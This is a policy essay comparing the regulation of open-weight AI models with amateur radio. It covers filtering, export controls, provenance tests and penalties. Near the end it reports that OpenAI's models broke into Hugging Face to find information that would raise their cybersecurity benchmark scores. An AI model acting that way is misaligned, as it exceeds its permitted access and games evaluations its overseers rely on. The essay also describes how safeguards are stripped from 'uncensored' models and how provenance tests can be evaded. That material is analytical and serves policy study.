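Opponents of licensing would rely instead on existing law, liability for companies that deploy models, voluntary documentation and rules set by model hubs. Wheeler stresses that fraud and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI. Each measure has a rough counterpart in amateur radio, though the comparison below is inferred.

| Measure | Nearest counterpart in amateur radio | Main difference |
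|---|---|---|
| Laws against fraud and hacking | The ban on deliberate interference | Victims may not know that anyone used a model |
| Liability for deployers | The control operator's responsibility for a station | Private users may be impossible to identify |
| Voluntary testing and documentation | Band plans | No general duty of good practice supports them |
| Hub rules | A repeater owner's right to exclude users | Excluded users can get the same files elsewhere |

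A voluntary AI code without licensing would be much like band plans without licences. The FCC can hold a licensed amateur responsible for interference caused by ignoring a plan. A publisher that ignored a voluntary AI code might face criticism or removal from a model hub, but no regulator could restrict its right to publish. Negligence suits could provide some accountability, since judges often consider what careful firms in the same business do. A victim would still have to trace the harm to a particular release and find a defendant who could pay.

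Wheeler would go further than most opponents of licensing by creating a new federal agency to set and enforce standards for the effects of all AI, whatever the size of the developer. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC standards because it gave off a weak radio signal. The manufacturer had to control the signal, but the child didn't need a licence. However, people who download models routinely alter them, which toy owners rarely do, so a model's derivatives might not meet a standard that the original met on release.

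The lighter system's success would depend largely on how companies behave when nobody can compel them. If most publishers tested their models and followed shared norms, liability might be enough to deal with those that didn't. Liability would be much less effective against a publisher with no assets in the country, or for harm that compensation could not repair.

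## The case for controlling the model instead of its users

Liability and voluntary norms both depend on finding whoever is responsible for a harm. Some people expect that search to fail too often once weights are public. They would control the model before anyone can download it, or put duties on the few companies that distribute models, rent out computers and sell chips.

Terms of use give publishers little control over strangers who download their models. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it. They also describe the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing its weights, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation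 and warnings to people who build on the model.

### Radio equipment with built-in limits

Most people who transmit by radio have never taken an examination. Laptops and wireless routers contain transmitters, but their owners need no licence because the manufacturer has built the limits into the device. Part 15 of the FCC's rules, which covers unlicensed equipment, limits the device's power, frequencies and stray emissions. Before selling a Wi-Fi router in the United States, the manufacturer must have it tested and certified. For Wi-Fi equipment on the 5-gigahertz bands, the manufacturer must also prevent outsiders from reprogramming it to exceed those limits. The owner only has to accept interference from others and stop using the router if it causes harmful interference.

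In 1978 the FCC restricted equipment to curb abuse that it could not prevent through licensing. Citizens Band users were buying amplifiers made for amateurs and transmitting far above the legal power limit. The FCC barred companies from selling amplifiers that worked between 24 and 35 MHz, a range that includes both the Citizens Band channels near 27 MHz and the amateurs' 10-metre band, which starts at 28 MHz. Licensed amateurs who had never broken a rule could no longer buy a new amplifier ready for that band, though they could still build or modify one for their own stations.

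The FCC loosened the restriction 28 years later, in *Amateur Service Rules* (2006). It dropped what it called unnecessary limits on manufacturers and narrowed the forbidden range to 26–28 MHz, which freed the 10-metre band. Companies still need certification to sell an amplifier that works below 144 MHz, and the amplifier must not be "capable of easy modification" for use in the forbidden range. The FCC estimated that only five to ten companies made amateur amplifiers, so it had far fewer companies to supervise than there were Citizens Band users.

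The original rule exempted amplifiers that amateurs had bought for their own stations before 28 April 1978. The FCC now plans to delete that exemption along with almost 400 other obsolete wireless provisions, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Announces Intent to Delete Minor Part 97 Provisions*. The ban on 26–28 MHz would remain, four decades after the FCC stopped requiring individual licences for Citizens Band.

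The amplifier rule meant the FCC didn't have to find each offender, but it restricted lawful users for a generation because of other people's misconduct. It also did nothing about amplifiers already in use. A rule on AI models would likewise do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, and it would need its own test of what counts as easy modification.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

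Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents and acquires most of its knowledge. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the model. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

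In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some were trained on the full collection and others on filtered versions.

The filter flagged any document containing at least two key terms from a list that another AI model had drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks, and the strictest version of the filter discarded the remaining 8.42%. O'Brien and colleagues also built a second step, a small text classifier that checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. In the final phase of training, this step reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

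The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder test in which the model did not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

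The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material. This made them more than ten times as resistant as the best post-training safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the post-training safeguards quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the material. This matters for open weights because most people who make derivatives don't want to remove a safeguard but could do so by accident.

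Even where filtering worked well, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, than for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Their models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3 and not competitive with other models of their own size, so the results do not show how well filtering would work on frontier models.

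Later experiments give some reason to expect that filtering would work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a long article with one medical paragraph would lose only that paragraph. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In medicine, the largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, but not of more distant ones.

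Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training as a model made with filtering alone.

Results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models help with drug and vaccine research, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. With filtering, increasing model size brought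 only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. Most of the lost performance was on a single viral family, the retroviruses, so a good average can hide how little a filter does for other families. The researchers also found that later training could restore the lost ability at modest cost, so filtering alone may only delay a determined user.

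### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro tests the approach near the frontier. The company says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of a model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

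| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the model's score 57 points above K3's, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The version that Moonshot made safer could still solve well over twice as many hacking tasks as K3, the model that had alarmed Washington in July.

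Timing probably explains part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. Its pretraining was already complete, so it presumably started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The filtering experiments trained models from scratch, which is much more expensive for a developer that wants to improve an existing model.

Hacking skills are also harder to separate from useful work than facts about pathogens are. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, plan several steps and use software tools, all of which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Deleting texts about cyberattacks doesn't remove a skill that the model can also learn from ordinary programming. The method therefore looks more promising for biological weapons than for hacking,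 because a user seeking such weapons depends more on specialised knowledge.

A certification rule would also need a fixed limit, because how dangerous K3.1 Pro looks depends on the comparison. It looks less dangerous than the version without the removal, but more dangerous than K3. Moonshot judged it against other open models, and DeepSeek's had already scored higher. By that standard, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

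### Hubs, cloud hosts and chips

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that these controls can still work after a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press notes that the American licensing category for AI models so far does not cover open weights, because nobody can practically contain their distribution once they are published. A control would have to apply to something else that developers or users need. The obvious candidates are model hubs, cloud hosts and chip sellers.

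A hub can act quickly and at little cost. Because downloads are concentrated among the most popular files, Hugging Face could cover much of its traffic by checking only those. The checks would work best in the first hours after publication, before many people had copies or a foreign hub such as Alibaba's ModelScope offered the files.

An export rule would be poorly suited to hubs. According to a Just Security article against blanket bans on software exports, such a rule would require developers to identify their users, which would destroy the core of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. A domestic rule on what hubs may host would address that misuse, but only for hubs the country can regulate.

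Cloud hosts offer more control over the largest models, which few users can run on their own computers. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that participants in the debate overstate the long-term importance of restricting chips and neglect the cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools through which people use AI.

American policy has started to move this way. According to the American Action Forum, export controls now extend to remote cloud services, since foreign customers can use advanced chips through them without importing the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing congressional interest in further limits on remote access. These measures could reach large-scale users of an open model as well as companies that train one, but they would not cover foreign hosts or the many small models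 that people run on their own laptops.

Chip controls work mainly before a model is published, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it for one user. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports evidence that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. They did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong open-weight model for far less than its American competitors. DeepSeek compensated with better memory management and artificially generated training data.

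Companies may also evade the controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. One expert quoted by The Cipher Brief believes that technology that verifies a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. But the government has not settled how strict to be. In January 2026 it reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described a choice between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls robustly.

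Even fully enforced chip controls would not regulate what a model contains. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that a seller has no say in what customers do with a chip. Chip controls can delay a developer, but they apply equally to harmless and dangerous models. Only a condition on the model itself, such as filtering or a test before release, would give the developer a reason to make it safer.

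### Lawful users and developers abroad

Amateurs on the 10-metre band lost access to amplifiers because other people misused them, and lawful users of AI models could suffer similarly. A vaccine researcher may need the virology knowledge that a filter removes. Hugging Face's investigators might have got less help in July from a model that knew less about cyberattacks. Regulators can make exceptions for qualified people when they license users, but a filtered model has the same gaps for everyone who downloads it.

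A developer could reduce this drawback by making two versions of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users. The developer would again have to vet people, but only those who need the removed knowledge.

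Filters can also remove much more than knowledge about weapons. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that simple keyword filters can suppress facts or historical events, while more advanced ones can remove abstract ideas and viewpoints. A government that required filtering would therefore have to let outsiders check which subjects were on its list. This could be awkward for weapons research, since a detailed list might help someone looking for dangerous material.

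Developers in other countries could ignore the rule, as they could a licence. Domestic users would then be limited to filtered models while attackers switched to unfiltered foreign ones. The US government met a related problem when it restricted Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, and it lifted the order within three weeks. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Another Just Security article, on American and Chinese technological power, says that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people on every continent are adapting open models.

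### The manufacturer's duty

Under Part 15, the manufacturer has to make the router comply because it designs the radio and can test it before sale. An AI developer is in a similar position because it chooses the pretraining documents, and someone who downloads the finished model cannot go back and filter them. A certification rule would therefore put the main duty on the few developers able to train a frontier model. Users would not have to pass an examination, and smaller publishers could start from a certified model if they preserved its safeguards.

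Certifying a model would be harder than certifying a router, because a laboratory can measure transmitter power in watts but has no comparable unit for dangerous knowledge. The filtering experiments suggest a partial substitute. A standard could set a maximum score on tests of a dangerous ability, and a minimum amount of further training needed for the model to regain that ability. Evaluators would have to raise the minimum as computing became cheaper.

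Modifying a model also has much wider effects than modifying an amplifier. Converting an amplifier for use at 27 MHz produces one illegal amplifier, and the next person has to repeat the work, whereas a person who restores a dangerous ability to a model can upload the result for everyone else to download. Like a release licence, certification would therefore have to cover major derivatives.

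## Whether anyone can observe what is done with released weights

A rule on derivative models works only if someone notices when it is broken. Supporters of release licences count on outside researchers and model hubs to notice, much as the FCC counts on amateurs to notice violations on the air. Wheeler's warning about pirate AI assumes that researchers and hubs will mostly fail to do so, as does much of the case for filtering a model before publication. The comparison with amateur radio is weakest here, because strangers can hear a radio station whether or not its operator wants them to, but they may never see a derivative model that is kept private.

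### Why amateurs can hear one another

When an amateur calls a friend 40 kilometres away, many other people at that distance can hear the call if they have a suitable receiver. Low power or a directional antenna reduces the audience, but a signal strong enough for the friend is usually strong enough for some strangers too. They don't need the operator's permission to listen, and the operator can't tell that they are listening.

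Listeners can also trace the signal to its source by direction finding, though the first bearings are only approximate. A two-degree error misses a transmitter 50 kilometres away by about 1.7 kilometres, so someone has to drive closer and take new bearings until they lead to one house. Shortwave signals are harder to trace because they often arrive from far beyond the horizon after bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Distant volunteers may only be able to name a region, which is one reason the FCC still needs field agents.

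However, a radio signal does not by itself identify its sender. Listeners can identify a station because the rules require stations to send call signs and the FCC to publish its licence list. Listeners also need to understand a message to tell whether it is a greeting or illegal business traffic. The ban on obscured messages makes this possible, though it also disadvantages amateurs in some ways.

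In 2013 amateur radio operator Don Rolph asked the FCC to allow encryption during emergencies, when volunteers may have to pass on medical information. More than 300 people commented, and opponents outnumbered supporters two to one. One supporter reported that talks about back-up communications for a city's hospital had broken down over encryption. The FCC dismissed the request in its *Order* (2013). It found no evidence that the ban on encryption was hampering emergency work, and explained that self-policing depends on listeners being able to tell whether a message breaks the rules.

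### The dispute over Winlink

Winlink is an email system that amateurs use over shortwave radio. It compresses messages, and the receiving station automatically requests a repeat of any piece that arrives damaged. A third party listening in can't request a repeat, and one missing piece can make the rest of a compressed message unreadable.

Theodore Rappaport, who founded a wireless research centre at New York University, argued in comments that NYU WIRELESS published in 2019 that such messages were "effectively encrypted" and that amateurs could not police messages they could not read. He supported a petition from Ron Kolarik, an amateur in Nebraska. Winlink (2019) objected that the petition would confine all its American shortwave stations to narrow parts of the bands. Later that year the university asked the FCC to declare that the existing ban covered messages that others cannot readily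 decode over the air.

ARRL (2019) opposed the university's request, pointing out that Morse code is encoded too and arguing that a message is not encrypted if the means to read it are generally available. Several people had told the FCC that they had decoded the disputed signals using public descriptions of the techniques. The maker of the Pactor modems that many Winlink stations use had also released monitoring software. According to ARRL's *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages* (2019), the university doubted that it would work in practice because shortwave reception usually loses some of the data.

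Gordon Gibby, who ran a Winlink station and was friendly with Winlink's developers, captured a Winlink message at a station that was not part of the exchange. He also wrote free decoding software, though using it requires a Pactor modem. His capture proved that an outsider can read a Winlink message, but not that outsiders usually can.

Winlink got around the problem in April 2019 by opening a website where licensed amateurs can search its messages. Winlink says in *US Amateur Radio Message Viewer* that the site is meant to help ARRL's monitors and other amateurs identify people who break the rules. Gibby (2019) estimated in *Beginning to bring closure to the WINLINK/RM-11831 debate* that about 1.1% of messages had been objectionable before users knew of the viewer. After about four months, he put the figure at one in 15,000 transfers, a more than 150-fold drop.

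Gibby was not neutral, and he acknowledged that he lacked some of the information needed for an exact starting figure. In *A Study of Winlink System Objectionable Email Incidence* (2019), he also attributed part of the drop to Kolarik's petition and to voluntary work by both sides. Still, such a large drop suggests people behave better when they know their peers can read what they send.

The FCC never settled the legal question. Its *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2023) removed an old limit on data speeds in the same proceeding but took no further action on the university's request.

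The viewer works because the messages pass through a system whose administrators can keep and search them, as Winlink's *Terms, Conditions and Privacy Policy* warns users. It doesn't depend on anyone overhearing a signal. A company that hosts an AI model has similar records of what its customers ask, but someone who runs the model at home sends nothing through a central system.

### A model on a private computer

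A computer can run a downloaded model without a network connection, reading the weights from its own disk and displaying answers to the user's text. An electricity meter records the power it uses, but a demanding video game might use just as much. In this respect, using a model privately is more like listening to a radio than transmitting with one, because others can pick up a transmission.

The user may later send others the results as an email or a program, but these carry no call sign. The developer learns nothing either, even when someone builds the model into an autonomous agent, as Toh and Jain note. A government would have to monitor people's own computers to observe such use directly, which is far more intrusive than listening to signals that anyone may receive. The alternative is to piece together evidence from the places where models or their outputs reach other people.

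### What hub records show

Hugging Face publishes data on every model it hosts. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), this data includes the uploader's account name, upload date, number of downloads and descriptive tags, all of which a program can collect. A researcher can therefore spot a new derivative on the day it appears.

Download figures are less informative. The hub gave only a running total for each model, so *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) had to record the totals every day to see how they changed. Downloads are so concentrated that volunteers could follow most of them by watching a few hundred models, but a dangerous derivative might not be among those models.

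Records of which model another was built from are also poor. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose) and 7% to models modified at least twice. But uploaders don't have to name the parent model, and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of models on the hub have no documented parent.

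Two groups of researchers have used the public records to count "uncensored" models, whose makers deliberately weakened the original safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of them as not suitable for all audiences. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies uploaded from January 2024 to early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts had uploaded originals, and 61% of those accounts had uploaded just one. Three accounts had uploaded 52% of the copies.

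The two totals are similar, although the second study ended about a year later, when the hub was much larger. The researchers probably searched and classified differently, so neither total is a precise count. Both studies show that outsiders can find thousands of altered models without special access, and that a hub's operators could start with a handful of accounts if they wanted to act.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used these models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. These records show what people built and published, but not how often anyone ran the applications or against whom.

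### Hosts, rented computers and the share of use they cover

A company that hosts an open model can see far more than a hub can, including its customers' requests and payments. But other people can't check its logs unless the host shares them, and a host that sells privacy may keep very few.

A cloud company that rents out bare computers knows less. It can see who is paying, which chips they are using and for how long, but not necessarily what they are running. For example, the weights of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of twelve Nvidia H200 chips, but a customer who rented twelve might be running K3 or a weather forecast. Such records can help investigate a known suspect, but they are a poor way to identify new ones.

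How much anyone could learn from these records depends on what share of use goes through hosts, and there seems to be no reliable figure for that. The share would differ greatly depending on whether it was measured by copies or by requests. Suppose 1,000 people and companies download a model, and 999 of them run it privately, making 100 requests a day each. The last is a hosting company that answers a million requests a day. Private users then have 99.9% of the copies but make about 9% of the requests.

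The hosted share is probably highest for the largest models and much lower for small ones. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

Even if hosts handle a large share of all use, they probably handle a smaller share of harmful use, because people with something to hide have the strongest reason to avoid them. For now, someone who wants the abilities of a frontier-size model may have to rent computing power, but that will be less true as smaller models improve.

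### Testing where a model came from

If the maker of a derivative does not name the parent model, a provenance test may still identify it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts to the models. Further training usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, and the test relies on this.

The tester picks random prompts with no obvious continuation and records the next token that each model produces. The similarity between a suspected derivative g and a possible parent f is the fraction of T prompts on which they agree:

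μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester compares g with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The tester identifies f as g's parent only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, g agrees with f on 520 and with the closest of ten controls on 410. The standard error of the difference is about 0.022, so the gap of 0.11 is nearly five standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. The test gets stricter as controls are added, because each comparison is another chance for a fluke. With ten controls, the strictest comparison must have a probability below 0.5%, and this one is far below that.

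The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of its positive results were correct on the more varied of two collections of models. Two medical models, for instance, may resemble each other simply because both learned from similar texts.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 to which the parent model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. They then ask the suspected derivative these questions, with the options in different orders. In one example, a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

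A tester who has a model's weights can compare them directly with those of models it may derive from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in a model of about 15 gigabytes and checks them against the same positions in possible parents. On one similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

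| Type of test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token (2025) | Answers from all the models | More than 600, up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of positive results right; 80–90% of derivatives found |
| Shared mistakes (2026) | Answers from the suspect; token scores from the parent | 770 pairs, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 87.8% of derivatives found, with false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs |
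| Sampled weights (2026) | Weights of both models | 15 models against 8 possible parents | 13 of 13 parents identified; no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs |

These results are not directly comparable. When Zhang and colleagues ran the next-token test on their own pairs, it found only 19% of derivatives at the same false-alarm rate, mainly because some parent models received plain text while the suspected derivatives received prompts in a chat format. When all the models got plain text, the next-token test separated related from unrelated pairs slightly better overall than the new test, but it still found fewer derivatives at the 1% limit.

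Tests on weights also withstand many ordinary changes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports a lineage score of at least 0.999 out of 1 after compression, merging and other alterations. Older methods are less dependable. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive further training clearly lowered the scores two of them gave some derivatives. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tests looking for a single parent also overlook models with several ancestors, and proposes identifying a set of likely ancestors instead.

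Comparing two models' weights can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers need not share any of its weights. So inspecting K3's weights would not have settled Washington's accusation that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is far too high for searching a whole hub. Suppose a regulator tested one million models for descent from a banned one, and 3,000 were derivatives. At the rates in *Stemma*, the test would find 2,634 of them and wrongly flag 9,970 other models, so about four out of five accusations would be false. The test is much more useful for checking a particular model that is already under suspicion. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it as the sole basis for enforcement.

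None of the three main tests in the table has been tried against a determined opponent. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to mislead the tester, while Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that evasion has defeated earlier methods. Every test also needs either the suspect model's weights or a way to query it, and the tester has neither if the model never leaves its user's computer.

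### Marks and incident reports

A developer could also put a mark in the text a model produces. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and slightly favours one half. An ordinary passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones, so if it contains 130, anyone with the key can be confident that it came from marked software. This works well for a hosted model, but someone who downloads the weights also controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the mark out.

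Marks inside the weights are harder to avoid. A developer can train a model to give a prearranged answer to a secret prompt, so that anyone who knows the prompt can identify the model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), such marks still worked after the models were compressed, and most survived further training on two other datasets. Such a mark is closer to a call sign, but the model gives it only when someone enters the secret prompt. The developer also has to add it before releasing the weights, so it can't help with models already in circulation.

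After a break-in, a hospital can describe what happened in an incident report, and reports from many victims may reveal a pattern. But even victims who know that the attacker used AI may not know which model it was. Investigators could try to identify the model from the text it produced alone. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested this on pairs of closely related models, where guessing would be right half the time. The method easily told some pairs apart but did only slightly better than guessing on others. An incident report may therefore point to a family of models without showing whether the attacker used the original or a derivative, or who made the derivative.

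### Watching releases and watching use

Publishing a model is more like transmitting by radio than running one is. Publishers want strangers to find their files, so they post them publicly under some kind of name, and other developers can examine them.

Developers already police releases in this way, although no licence requires it. In June 2024 they showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another team's work. That September, people comparing weights found that Reflection-70B was not what its publisher had claimed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web.

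Bin Adil and Aamir, who recount these cases, say people argued over the Huawei figure for days until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. No neutral body could repeat the analysis. Amateurs who disagree about interference can eventually turn to the FCC, and a release licence could give AI developers a similar place to take their evidence.

Peers have no comparable way to observe later use. They may notice a malicious application on GitHub, and a host may notice a suspicious customer, but neither will know about someone who downloads a model and works alone. Privately shared files are almost as hard to trace. Peer enforcement could therefore support conditions on publishing, such as naming the parent model or testing a derivative, but it could do little to enforce a rule about what people may do with their own copies.

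### What would settle the matter

A field trial could show how well provenance tests work outside the laboratory. An independent team would collect real derivative models, including merged, heavily retrained and very large ones, whose makers had privately disclosed the parent models. The team would withhold the parents' identities from the testers and pay a second group to disguise some of the derivatives.

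The trial should measure false alarms much more precisely than past studies have. The 1% rate in *Stemma* comes from six or seven mistakes in 672 unrelated pairs. If the rate were one in 10,000, the search of a million models would produce about 100 false accusations instead of nearly 10,000, and about 96% of accusations would be right. To show that a test is that accurate, researchers would need around 30,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms. About 250 unrelated models would provide enough pairs, although pairs that share a model are not fully independent.

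Outside researchers could police publication with some confidence if the tests also caught most disguised derivatives. If derivatives were easy to disguise, a licensing system would have to rely on their makers to declare what they had altered.

The trial would not show how much use is private. Measuring that would require hosts to report how many requests they handle for each open model, and researchers to survey people and companies that run their own copies. Investigators could add the most useful figure by recording whether the offender in each solved case of serious misuse had used a host, a rented computer or a private machine. Solved cases would overstate the role of hosts, because offenders who leave logs are easier to catch. If most offenders had used private machines despite this bias, better monitoring of hosts would do little to prevent misuse.

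## Who is harmed by a violation, and whether a release can be undone

Detecting a violation matters little unless someone has a reason to act on it. On the amateur bands, the people who notice interference are usually the people it bothers. An operator whose conversation disappears under a stronger signal notices at once and wants to find out who is responsible. The same operator will want to use the band again and depends on others to listen before they transmit. Compliance is therefore partly an exchange in which each operator gives up some convenience for a usable band.

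Misuse of a model rarely harms the other people who use it. If someone strips the safeguards from a model and uses it to break into a hospital, everyone else's copy works as well as before. The hospital is harmed, but it never joined the community and has no say in its norms. Developers and users may even gain from lax norms, since skipping tests saves money and many people want models that don't refuse requests, judging by the thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Peer enforcement is poor at preventing harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, because the people best placed to notice violations are little affected by them.

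Both fields have exceptions. Amateurs sometimes interfere with emergency services, as in the Pittsburgh and Idaho cases. Other amateurs did not help solve the Pittsburgh case, so even in radio, peers may contribute little when the victims are outsiders.

AI companies can also be victims. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find information that would help them score better on a cybersecurity benchmark. A scandal could hurt developers more widely if governments responded by restricting all open publication, much as amateurs lost access to new 10-metre amplifiers because of Citizens Band users. Publishers therefore share an interest in restraining the most careless among them, but a publisher that skips its tests keeps all the savings while the damage to open models' reputation is spread across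 all publishers.

### Switching off a transmitter and withdrawing a model

The interference in Pittsburgh stopped when the amateur handed over his radio. Microsoft had a different experience with VibeVoice, a family of open-weight speech models. On 25 August 2025 it published a version that could turn a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code. It explained in *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe the misuse.

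Copies of the model stayed available. AEmotion Studio's Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice*, offers the larger version of the speech model, which can imitate a voice from a recorded sample. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft withdrew those weights too, but someone had uploaded a copy the day before. Other developers restored the missing code. Microsoft had released everything under a copyright licence that lets anyone redistribute the files, so the copies appear to be lawful. Microsoft still links to the weights of a smaller version.

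Microsoft could still change what it published next. Its December 2025 speech model came with preset voices, and AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft withheld the component needed to create new ones. Suspending a release licence would likewise affect what a developer publishes next.

Removing a model's files from a hub can still reduce misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual offenders, though motivated people can find copies elsewhere. The publisher also cannot make anyone who already has the weights install an update.

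A model may become less dangerous even while it remains available. One that is good at exploiting today's software becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix the flaws it can find. Voice imitation has no equivalent fix, because nobody can change people's hearing to detect it. The permanence of a release therefore matters more for some harms than for others, depending on how fast people can defend against them.

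### Why gentle penalties suit small violations

Enforcement in amateur radio starts gently and escalates, which makes sense when violations are frequent, minor and often accidental. A warning letter takes little effort and lets the FCC save its few agents for operators who ignore it. But this works only if everyone else can tolerate the harm until the penalties become serious.

Suppose that violators care only about money and think no further than the next violation. Each violation gains them *g*, and they face a penalty *F* if detected, which happens with probability *p*. They will comply when the expected penalty, *pF*, is greater than *g*, so *F* must exceed *g/p*.

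| | Amateur who exceeds the power limit | Company that skips a required safety test | Criminal who runs a copied model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the violator | $20 an evening | $2 million | $1 million |
| Chance of detection | 5% an evening | 80% | 2% |
| Harm to others | $100 an evening | $500 million | $10 million |
| Penalty needed to cancel the gain | $400 | $2.5 million | $50 million |

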